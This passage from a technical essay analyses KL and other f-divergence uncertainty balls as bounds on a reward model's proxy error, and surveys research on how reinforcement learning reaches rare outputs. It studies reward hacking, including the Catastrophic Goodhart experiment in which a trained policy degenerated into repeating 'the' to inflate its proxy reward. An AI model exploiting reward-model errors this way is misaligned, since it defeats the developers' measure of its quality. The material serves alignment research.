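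| Divergence | Radius | Probability of the costliest scenario | Probabilities of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson chi-squared | 1.845 | 0.635 | 0.229, 0.135, 0, 0, 0 |
| KL | 0.923 | 0.721 | 0.151, 0.105, 0.011, 0.008, 0.005 |
| Reverse KL | 0.923 | 0.775 | 0.077, 0.064, 0.031, 0.029, 0.025 |
| Reverse KL, costliest unobserved | 1.107 | 0.627 | 0.131, 0.107, 0.049, 0.046, 0.040 |

At this radius, the worst-case distribution in the Pearson ball gives three scenarios zero probability. Scenarios drop out one at a time as the radius grows, starting with the one with the lowest loss. In a KL ball, every scenario keeps some probability until all but the one with the highest loss drop out at once.

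In the last row, a scenario that never occurred receives a probability of 63 percent, mostly because the sample is so small. With five observations, the radius of 1.107 allows an unseen share of up to 1 − e^(−1.107), or 67 percent. With 100 observations of the other five scenarios, the radius would be about 0.055 and the largest possible share about 5 percent.

Love and Bayraksan recommend a divergence that cannot pop when the scenarios come only from observation and there is little theory about the problem. They find popping useful when experts add unobserved scenarios of interest, because the optimization can then assign those scenarios a probability. This requires someone to specify the scenario first, so for the reward model, a developer would have to include E among the possible outputs and know or bound its proxy error.

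One of their special cases makes the treatment of unseen outcomes especially transparent. Let f(t) be zero if t is at least 1 − β and infinite otherwise. The ball then contains every distribution that keeps at least a fraction 1 − β of each probability under Q, and the remaining probability β can go anywhere. The worst-case mean is

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\beta\,\sup_z \ell(z),$$

where the supremum covers every outcome on the list, seen or unseen. With β = 0.1, the running example gives 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.644, the mean error of the policy that produces E a tenth of the time.

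### Standard and restricted balls

A published method may exclude unseen outcomes even if its divergence has a finite growth constant. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the standard ball, which contains every P with a divergence of at most r from Q, from the restricted ball, which also requires P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q and so excludes any P that puts probability on unseen outcomes. The two balls are the same for KL and Pearson, but the restricted ball is smaller for total variation, Hellinger, reverse KL and Neyman.

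Kuhn and colleagues credit the restricted ball to Ben-Tal and colleagues, and report that most work on total variation uses it. One attraction is that when Q is the empirical distribution, every distribution in the restricted ball is a reweighting of the training examples, so finding the worst case is a convex problem with finitely many variables. The problem can also be tractable with unseen scenarios. According to Love and Bayraksan, the dual formula of Ben-Tal and colleagues still holds when some scenarios have probability zero under Q, as long as the list of scenarios is finite.

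The restriction to absolutely continuous P excludes only outcomes to which Q gives a probability of exactly zero. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) adopts this restriction and studies the probability that a loss, such as an insurance claim, exceeds a very high level x. Under its reference distribution, this probability is positive at every level and tends to zero as x rises. For a smooth f with a finite growth constant c_f, the worst-case probability in the ball instead approaches the positive share ε for which f(1 − ε) + c_f ε equals the radius. In a reverse KL ball of radius 0.1, that share is about 9.5 percent, so the ball allows about a 9.5 percent chance of a loss above any level, however high. In a KL ball, the worst-case probability tends to zero.

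### The worst mean error with E included

Total variation gives the simplest worst case. The distance between P and Q is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, regardless of how far it moves. The worst case within a ball of radius r therefore moves probability r from the outcomes with the smallest loss to the outcome with the largest.

In the running example, the smallest error is 0.1, for A and C, and the largest is 5, for E. With a radius of 0.1, the worst mean error is

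$$0.16-0.1\times 0.1+0.1\times 5=0.65.$$

In the restricted ball, the worst-case distribution has to put the probability on D instead, and the worst mean error is 0.16 − 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.19. The two sets have the same name and radius in much of the literature, but one bound is more than three times the other.

Reverse KL also has a simple formula. Let M be the largest loss of any outcome, seen or unseen, and suppose that an unseen outcome has this loss. For any P in the ball,

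$$M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\ge\;\sum_{i:\,q_i>0} q_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,(M-\ell_i)\;\ge\;e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}\,G,\qquad G=\exp\Big(\sum_i q_i\log(M-\ell_i)\Big).$$

The second inequality holds because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean. The mean loss is therefore at most M − G e^(−r). In the example, M is 5 and G is about 4.839, and the worst-case mean loss equals this bound at every radius above about 0.0002.

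The table compares the worst mean errors. The same radius means something different in each divergence, so values are best compared within a column.

| Radius | KL | Total variation, restricted | Total variation, standard | Reverse KL, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.257 |
| 0.100 | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.650 | 0.621 |
| 0.767 | 0.300 | 0.373 | 3.902 | 2.753 |
| 2.303 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 5.000 | 4.516 |

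The KL and restricted columns stop at 0.4, the error of D, while the other two rise toward 5. The policy that produces E a tenth of the time has a mean error of 0.644. Its total variation distance from Q is exactly 0.1, so the total variation bound of 0.65 is valid for it. Its reverse KL divergence is 0.105, just outside the ball of radius 0.1, and the reverse KL bound of 0.621 is slightly too low.

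### Only the costliest unseen outcome matters

Moving a given amount of probability to an unseen outcome adds the same amount to the divergence whichever unseen outcome receives it, so the worst-case distribution puts all of its unseen probability on the one with the largest loss. Love and Bayraksan prove that only the scenario with the largest loss can go from zero to positive probability. Gao and Kleywegt add that, if all losses differ, the worst-case distribution gives positive probability to at most one outcome that has zero probability under Q.

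The bound therefore depends on the largest loss in the whole outcome space. The dual problem in Kuhn and colleagues' survey shows this for every divergence with a finite growth constant. It minimizes an expression that contains only averages under Q, over two variables λ₀ and λ, subject to

$$\lambda_0+\lambda\,c_f\;\ge\;\sup_z \ell(z).$$

Losses outside the support of Q affect the bound only through this constraint. For KL, c_f is infinite, so the constraint has no effect for any positive λ. If the error of E were five million, the KL bound would not change, but the total variation bound at radius 0.1 would be about 500,000. If the loss has no upper limit, the total variation bound is infinite at every positive radius.

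Gao and Kleywegt consider this behaviour even worse than excluding unseen outcomes. They tested it on a stock-ordering problem with demand between 0 and 100, where each unit of excess stock or unmet demand costs 1. In one version, demand followed the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses. They drew 50 or 500 observations and set the radius so that the ball would contain the true distribution with more than 95 percent probability. The worst-case distribution in the reverse KL ball had a large spike at a demand of 100, which has a true probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With 50 observations, the spike was so large that the resulting order was far too cautious. Raising the upper limit on demand would move the spike to the new limit, and in many applications that limit is arbitrary.

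This objection is strong for customers, who do not choose their demand to hurt the seller, but weaker for an optimized policy, which may well concentrate on the output with the largest proxy error. The bound is hard to use in practice because it requires the largest proxy error over all possible outputs, including those nobody has examined. A developer can limit this error by confining both rewards to a fixed range. If both lie between 0 and 1, no proxy error exceeds 1, and an unseen share of 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the worst mean. But this bound comes from the range of the rewards, so it would be the same for a reward model that is wrong about every unseen output.

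### All or nothing for distributions that share no outcomes with Q

A policy that always produces E shares no outcomes with Q. Every ratio p/q in the support of Q is then zero, and all the probability lies outside it, so the divergence is

$$D_f(P,Q)=f(0)+c_f.$$

The largest possible divergence from Q is f(0) + c_f. Since f is convex, f(t) is at most f(0) + c_f t, and averaging this bound under Q and adding the term for unseen outcomes gives the result. The maximum is 1 for total variation, 2 for Hellinger, and infinite for the other four divergences in the first table.

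A total variation ball with a radius below 1 therefore excludes the policy that always produces E, and a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution on the outcome space. No radius admits this policy while excluding a worse one. No reverse KL or Neyman ball of finite radius contains the policy, although these balls can contain policies that produce E 99 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues apply this result to continuous outcomes. A continuous distribution shares no outcomes with the empirical distribution, so the divergence between the two always takes its maximum value. An f-divergence ball around the data therefore contains either every continuous distribution or none.

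A bound can still hold for a distribution outside the ball, but it can also be far below the actual loss. Suppose the lookup table from the previous section has a loss of 1 on every input outside its training data. Its worst-case loss is then 0.1 in a total variation ball of radius 0.1, and 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095, in a reverse KL ball of the same radius. If new inputs never repeat a training example, the actual loss is 1.

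Liu and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even when the loss is continuous in both the decision and the outcome. For outcomes distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 and any positive radius r, they construct a loss for which some decision always has a true mean loss above its worst case in the reverse KL ball. With only finitely many outcomes, however, the probability that any decision exceeds its bound falls roughly like e^(−rN) as the number of observations N grows, and no smaller closed and convex ambiguity set achieves this rate for every continuous loss that depends only on the outcome. They recover a guarantee for continuous outcomes by combining the divergence with a distance that accounts for how close outcomes are to each other.

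## Zero probability and very small probability

The proof that a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball excludes E requires E to have exactly zero probability under Q. Whether real outputs meet this condition depends on what Q represents. For a reward model, Q could be the set of labelled examples, the source that produced them, or the reference policy. Almost every text has zero probability under the labelled examples, but a language model normally gives every finite text a positive probability. If Q is the reference policy, a KL ball can therefore contain policies that produce E, as long as their divergence from Q is within the ball's radius.

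### Three candidates for Q

If Q is the empirical distribution of the labelled examples, an optimized policy will almost always produce texts outside the support of Q, but so will the reference policy before any optimization.

The source is whatever process produced the examples. In the standard pipeline, developers sample the responses from the fine-tuned model, so for the same prompts the source is the reference policy. If the responses came from people or from several models, nobody can calculate a text's probability under the source, and samples alone cannot show that it is zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound for an outcome that never appears in n independent samples. With confidence 1 − α, its probability is at most 1 − α^(1/n), which is slightly less than log(1/α)/n. For 8,192 samples and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.00037.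 Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million samples.

The reference policy writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number z_v, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a finite text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Wu and colleagues note that this requires finite logits and no token masking.

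Common ways of generating text do mask tokens. For example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 95 percent and sets the rest to zero. A policy that gives any probability to a removed token has infinite KL divergence from the truncated reference policy, even if its divergence from the full softmax is small.

| Q | Probability of E | KL divergence of a policy that produces E |
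|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | zero | infinite |
| Source of the examples | unknown, possibly very small | unknown |
| Reference policy, full softmax | positive | depends on the share of E |
| Reference policy, top-p sampling | zero if E needs a removed token | infinite in that case |

### The price of a rare output

Suppose an output has probability q under Q, and a policy produces it with probability a, which is larger than q. As with unseen outputs, the divergence is smallest if the policy keeps all other outputs in their original proportions. It is then

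$$a\log\frac{a}{q}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that raising the total probability of the correct answers to a question by a given amount requires the least divergence from the original distribution when the probability of every correct answer is multiplied by one common factor and that of every incorrect answer by another. The proof works for any set of outputs.

Now suppose Q gives E a probability of one in a million and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. A policy that produces E a tenth of the time has a KL divergence from Q of about 1.06 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. For a policy that always produces E, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats.

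The next table recalculates the worst mean error in the KL ball for this new Q.

| Radius | Worst mean error if E has probability zero | Worst mean error if E has probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.205 | 0.226 |
| 0.767 | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| 1.060 | 0.327 | 0.656 |
| 2.303 | 0.400 | 1.153 |
| 13.816 | 0.400 | 5.000 |

At a radius of 1.06, the bound doubles. It is now valid for the policy that produces E a tenth of the time, whose mean error is 0.644. The bound also depends on the size of E's error, which had no effect when E's probability was zero. To calculate the bound, a developer has to know both that error and E's probability of one in a million, and can't learn either from the labelled examples.

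The KL divergence needed to give E a share a grows only logarithmically as E's reference probability q shrinks. Dividing q by a million adds 13.8a nats. A 10 percent share requires about 2.4 nats if q is 10⁻¹², and about 22.7 nats if q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The divergence still goes to infinity as q goes to zero, consistent with the exclusion proof.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example of a much rarer output, a text with a log-probability of −1339.70 under the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds such a number to zero, so a program that multiplies probabilities instead of adding their logarithms will wrongly return zero. A policy that produces this text 1 percent of the time and otherwise matches Llama has a divergence of about 13.35 nats, nearly the same as a policy that always produces E when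 E has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. A policy that always produces the text has a divergence of about 1,340 nats.

Exploiting this text would also achieve little, because its proxy reward is only about 2.6 above Llama's average. If it made up 1 percent of responses, the mean would rise by about 0.026. Kwa and colleagues point out that selecting high-scoring ordinary responses gains far more for the same divergence. Keeping only the best fraction p of responses produces a divergence of log(1/p), so 13.35 nats corresponds to keeping the best one in about 630,000.

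However, a low probability does not make a text unusual. Wu and colleagues measured the responses of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to mathematics problems. The average response had 10,422 tokens, with an average entropy of 0.44 nats per token. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of −4,600 for the typical log-probability, far below −1,340. Making one ordinary response certain would require a divergence of thousands of nats, but a policy can produce many different responses of the same kind with a much smaller divergence. The relevant probability is therefore the total probability of all outputs that share a fault.

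### A bound for any rare event

A KL ball limits how probable an event can become, such as "the reward model overrates the response by more than 4". Suppose the event has probability q under Q. The formula from the second exclusion proof gives KL(P, Q) ≥ E_P[g] − log E_Q[e^g] for any bounded function g. Let g equal log(1/q) when the event occurs and zero otherwise.

1. The first term is P(event) × log(1/q).
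2. The average inside the logarithm is q × (1/q) + (1 − q) = 2 − q, which is less than 2.
3. If the divergence is at most r, then r ≥ P(event) × log(1/q) − log 2.

Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{event})\le\frac{r+\log 2}{\log(1/q)}.$$

For a radius of 1.06 and a probability of one in a million, the bound is 12.7 percent, compared with an exact maximum of about 10 percent. For the text with log-probability −1339.70 and a radius of 13.35, the bound is 1.05 percent. When r exceeds log(1/q) − log 2, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore useless.

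The bound depends on q only through its logarithm, so halving the bound at a fixed radius requires squaring q. Reducing the frequency of a fault in the reference policy from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only halves the bound.

If the proxy error during the event is at most M, the event adds at most M(r + log 2)/log(1/q) to the mean error. At small radii, a rare event therefore adds little to the mean error unless its own error is large compared with log(1/q). The value of log(1/q) is 13.8 for a probability of one in a million and about 1,340 for the text that Kwa and colleagues examined.

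### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

In some reward distributions, the size of extreme rewards grows faster than log(1/q). Kwa and colleagues show that a KL limit then gives no protection, however small the radius. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive number k,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{kt}\,\Pr(X>t)=\infty.$$

A reward is heavy-tailed under Q if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For such a reward, for every target M and every positive ε, there is a distribution with a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

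The proof raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Because the rewards given more probability all exceed t, the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the original distribution is about (c/t) log(1/q_t), where q_t is the original probability of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q_t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

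The table applies this construction with c = 10 to two tails. In every row, the mean reward rises by about 10 or more.

| Threshold t | Share of rewards above t | KL price if q_t = t⁻³ | KL price if q_t = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain falls almost to zero as the gain comes from rarer and more extreme rewards, whereas with the exponential tail it levels off at 10 nats.

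The dual formula for the worst-case mean loss in a KL ball leads to the same conclusion. It contains the average of e^{ℓ/λ} under Q. If the loss is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every λ, so the worst-case mean is infinite at every positive radius. For a light-tailed loss, Kwa and colleagues show that the mean stays bounded in any ball and approaches the mean under Q as the radius shrinks.

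"Catastrophic Goodhart" extends the heavy-tail theorem from reward distributions to the policies of language models. If the proxy error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies close to the reference policy have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but a true reward no better than the reference policy's. The name refers to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. All of these policies stay within the support of the reference policy, so optimization can be dangerous even if every output has a positive probability under Q.

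Kwa and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation without policy training. They drew N candidates, each with a random true reward and an independent random error, and kept the one with the highest sum. With normally distributed errors, the average true reward of the selected candidate rose steadily as N grew to 65,536. With lognormal and Student-t errors, it rose and then fell. In five of these six cases, the decline began at an N of about 100 or 1,000. Selecting the best of N samples cannot produce an output with zero probability under Q.

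In a further experiment, they trained a language model on a proxy reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, while steering the KL divergence toward 0.5. At first the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many "the"s. Later its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.

These results do not show that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that the two open reward models they tested were probably light-tailed. The models had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences generated by Llama with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three cases. The larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, although one standard estimator was consistent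 with a light tail there too.

This evidence covers only the part of the tail that sampling reaches. A feature that never appears in 16,000 independent responses may still have a probability of almost 0.0002, and the event bound allows an optimizer to make it common with a KL divergence of only a few nats. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible sequence. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited context length has finitely many inputs, so its rewards are bounded and their distribution cannot be heavy-tailed. They count a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

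A light tail does not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty while optimizing the proxy raises the true reward without limit. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed true reward falling when they optimized a proxy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because outputs with large errors may also have features that people dislike.

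### Nominal and empirical support

If a model gives every text a positive probability, no output is impossible before reinforcement learning. But some outputs are so improbable that nobody would ever have seen them, and reinforcement learning can make them common. Wu and colleagues use two notions of support to distinguish impossible outputs from very improbable ones. Nominal support contains everything with a positive probability, however small. Empirical support contains the questions for which a model produces at least one correct answer in a fixed number of attempts.

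They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. This differs from optimizing a learned reward model, but correct answers to hard questions are, like E, rare outputs with a high reward. The program also identifies them automatically, so researchers can count how many become reachable.

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after such training. They used between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question for every model except the last in the table, which had 256. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the original model did.

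| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although training usually made single attempts more accurate. The paper calls this limit an "invisible leash", but the gains, though small, were not zero.

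Some apparent gains disappear with enough attempts. On a set of dice problems, the original 1.5B model solved none in one attempt, 48 percent in 1,024 attempts, and all of them in 8,192. ProRL solved 18 percent in one attempt and all of them in 32. With only one attempt per problem, training would have seemed to create the ability from nothing. The original model might also be able to solve questions in the "gained" column, because failing 8,192 times is compatible with a success probability of up to about one in 2,700.

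### How training reaches rare outputs

These algorithms learn from the model's own samples, which makes it hard for a rare output to become common. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, analyse a simplified case with a single token. The expected change in a token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability, so the logit of a very rare token hardly changes even if that token is the best choice. They argue that training first favours good tokens that the model already samples often, which can narrow the range of solutions. Continued training may later find better tokens and widen the range again.

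Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe an obstacle for methods that compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the group has no effect on the model. Across five models, ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When Cai et al. added worked solutions from a stronger model for 20 problems in each of three rounds, the share rose by 9.8 points over the original models. Here, the new solutions came partly from outside the model's own samples.

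In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) report that rarity lowers the odds of discovery but does not impose a fixed barrier. They trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another, and they controlled how rare switching was through the training data. A run of reinforcement learning usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. The best predictor of success, calculated before training, was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did.

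In 90 runs with a standard budget of 102,400 attempts, no model learned to switch when the training data showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. The runs reduced the probability of switching by a quarter to a half. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. If the same threshold held for E at one in a million, a run would need about 35 million attempts to have a 50% chance of learning to produce it.

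This estimate assumes that the reward gives no credit for getting close. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared all-or-nothing rewards with rewards that give credit for partial progress. One task was to produce a particular film quotation, which a small model initially did about 0.5 percent of the time. All-or-nothing rewards raised this to 10 percent, and rewards for similarity to the quotation raised it to nearly 50 percent. On a competition mathematics problem, another model's success rate rose from 3.9 percent to 10.2 percent with all-or-nothing rewards and to 92.2 percent with credit for intermediate steps.

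Partial credit was not always enough. Clay and colleagues trained the model to avoid the correct answer to the mathematics problem, then trained it with partial credit. It still did not give the correct answer in any of 128 test samples, but its reward for intermediate steps increased, so it had relearned part of the solution.

A learned reward model is closer to the partial-credit case than to the all-or-nothing one, because it gives every response a numerical score. If responses somewhat like E also score somewhat too high, the optimizer can approach E in small steps instead of having to sample it by chance. Training may then reach E much more easily than its initial probability suggests. If nothing on the way to E scores well, the count of 35 million attempts is a better estimate of how hard E is to reach.

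In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that RL training can also combine familiar steps into new ones. They pretrained a model on single steps of a symbol-rewriting puzzle, then rewarded only well-formed solutions that reached the correct final symbol. The hardest test problems needed more single steps than the length limit allowed. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but after RL it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several legal steps into one, although the pretraining data contained no merged steps. The result carried over to a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logical circuits.

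The losses in these studies have a similar explanation. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles for which a program can list every solution. As training raised single-attempt accuracy from 5 to 29 percent, the share of all solutions that appeared within 320 samples per puzzle fell from 34 to 11 percent. Supplying only the first number and operation of a solution type that the trained model rarely started raised the model's success with that type from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. The model could still complete many of these solutions, but it had almost stopped beginning them.

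*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how such narrowing limits repeated sampling. If a model samples K tokens at the same point, the expected number of different tokens is the sum over all tokens v of 1 − (1 − p_v)^K, where p_v is the probability of v. As the most likely token's probability approaches 1, this number approaches 1 for any fixed K. The other tokens keep positive probabilities, so the model's nominal support does not shrink.

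Reports from 2026 still disagree on which effect dominates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, found gains at every number of attempts, including on problems the model had never solved before. The starting point seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results with both 1 and 32 attempts, but applying it after supervised fine-tuning lowered the result with 32. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) found narrowing on some skills and expansion on others in a single run.

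Optimizers make some very rare outputs common, and do so more easily when the reward also favours intermediate steps. Overall, the evidence does not support the premise that they find outputs with zero probability under the reference policy.

### New responses and selected responses

The premise is true if Q is the set of labelled examples. But if zero probability under this Q removed all assurance, it seems that nobody could trust any learned model on new data. Nearly every response a chatbot writes is new, so it has zero probability under Q, and even the reference policy has an infinite KL divergence from Q. Yet reward models often score new responses about as well as old ones.

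In ordinary use, however, the assurance comes from independent sampling, not from membership in a KL ball. Suppose a reward model's error always lies between 0 and 1, and a developer measures it on 10,000 fresh responses from the source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent observations, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the true mean error exceeds the measured mean by more than about 0.012. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible texts or on whether any of the 10,000 responses appeared in the training data. It does require that the developer fix the reward model before drawing the sample and that future responses come from the same source.

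Independent sampling also bounds the probability of rare faults. If none of the 10,000 responses has a particular serious fault, then with 95 percent confidence the fault's probability under the source is at most about 0.0003. This bound applies to a fault that the developer specifies in advance, not to the set of all unseen texts, whose total probability can be close to 1.

Optimization removes this support because the training algorithm selects new responses for their proxy reward, so they are no longer independent samples from the source. A fault with a probability of 0.0003 under the source can reach about 18 percent under a policy that diverges from the source by 1 nat, and about 69 percent at 5 nats. Fresh samples from the source would still show the fault an average of 3 times in 10,000.

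The objection is right that being unseen is not evidence of a large error. A KL ball around the labelled examples excludes a policy that writes new, ordinary responses and a policy that always produces E, both for the same reason. Using the reference policy as Q separates these two cases. The reference policy then has a divergence of zero, while always producing E has a divergence of 13.8 nats. But the divergence still depends on how rare an output is under Q, not on whether the reward model is wrong about it. A policy that begins every response with a harmless greeting also has a divergence of 13.8 nats if the reference policy uses that greeting once in a million responses.

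## The same ball as a guarantee and as a limit on the optimizer

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball can serve as a guarantee or a constraint in reward optimization. As a guarantee, it contains the distributions for which a developer has a bound on the reward model's mean error. If no distribution in the ball produces E, the bound does not cover policies that do. As a constraint, it contains the distributions the policy may adopt, so leaving out E protects the developer by preventing the policy from producing it.

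### A certificate for a policy that stays inside

Let W(r) be the worst mean proxy error in a ball of radius r around Q. The true reward is the proxy reward minus the proxy error, so every policy π in the ball satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{true reward}] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy reward}] - W(r).$$

In the running example, where E has probability zero under Q, W(r) is 0.300 at a radius of 0.767. This value does not bound the mean error of an unconstrained policy, which could produce E every time and have a mean error of 5. If training keeps the policy's divergence from Q below 0.767, the policy never produces E and its mean error is at most 0.300.

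The guarantee and the constraint must use the same centre. The guarantee is centred on the distribution where the developer measured the reward model's errors, while training usually limits divergence from the reference policy. In the standard pipeline, these two distributions match. But if the labelled responses came from other models, a policy can stay close to its reference and still lie outside the ball that the guarantee covers.

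When the ball is centred on the reference policy, a developer can check the constraint without human labels. The optimized policy and the reference policy both assign a computable probability to every response, so the average log-ratio of these probabilities over the optimized policy's samples estimates the divergence.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives certificates for policies within a fixed drift of the initial policy, with expected KL divergence as the main example. All the methods it compares can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far. The certificates also depend on how well the reward model's training distribution covers the policy's responses, and assume that this distribution gives every response a positive probability.

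### The KL-regularized optimum

Developers usually add a penalty to the objective instead of imposing a hard limit. With proxy reward R, reference policy π_ref and a positive coefficient β, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A policy that produces anything outside the support of π_ref has an infinite penalty, so only policies within the support can be optimal. Define

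$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

and assume that Z is finite. This is the exponential reweighting that nature uses in a KL ball, with the proxy reward in place of the loss and β in place of λ. The identity behind that result now gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_\beta).$$

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only if π = π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum.

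If all five responses in the example have the same true reward, the optimized policy is exactly the worst-case distribution. With β = 0.1, it produces D with probability 0.587, and its mean error of 0.300 equals the worst case for its radius. A developer therefore cannot assume that the worst case is too pessimistic for an optimized policy.

As in the KL ball, an output that starts at zero probability stays at zero. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, argue directly that an output with positive probability also keeps some. If a policy never produces some output in the reference policy's support, moving a small probability ε to that output lowers the penalty by about βε log(1/ε). For small enough ε, this exceeds any loss of reward, which is proportional to ε. KL-regularized training can therefore make a fault of the reference policy rarer,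 but its optimum never eliminates the fault.

A penalty also implies a limit on the divergence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) points out that exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalized objective. If training starts from the reference policy, the divergence is therefore at most the gain in proxy reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. A ball of that radius contains policies that produce an output about three quarters of the time when the reference policy produces it one time in a million.

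### What the exclusion costs

The exclusion applies equally to good outputs. Suppose a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others 0, and the reference policy answers correctly with probability p. Summing π_β over the correct answers gives the success probability of the optimum:

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With β = 0.1, a success probability of one in a thousand rises to about 96 percent, and one in a million rises to about 2 percent. Matrenok and colleagues treat p = 0 as a boundary case, in which every policy with finite divergence always fails. The reward is then constant, so the optimum is the reference policy. The same is true at p = 1, where every policy with finite divergence always succeeds.

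They also examine an objective that rewards at least one correct answer in k attempts. Its optimum is the same as for a single attempt with β divided by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), which weakens the penalty on hard problems. With k = 8 and β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million success probability rises to about 23 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single attempt. If p = 0, the success probability stays at zero for every k.

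Some training methods restrict the support further. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, analyse training on a fixed set S of responses that the developer samples once from the reference policy. By the formula for J, a policy π falls short of the optimum by β KL(π, π_β). Among policies that produce only responses in S, the closest to π_β is π_β conditioned on S, so the smallest possible shortfall is

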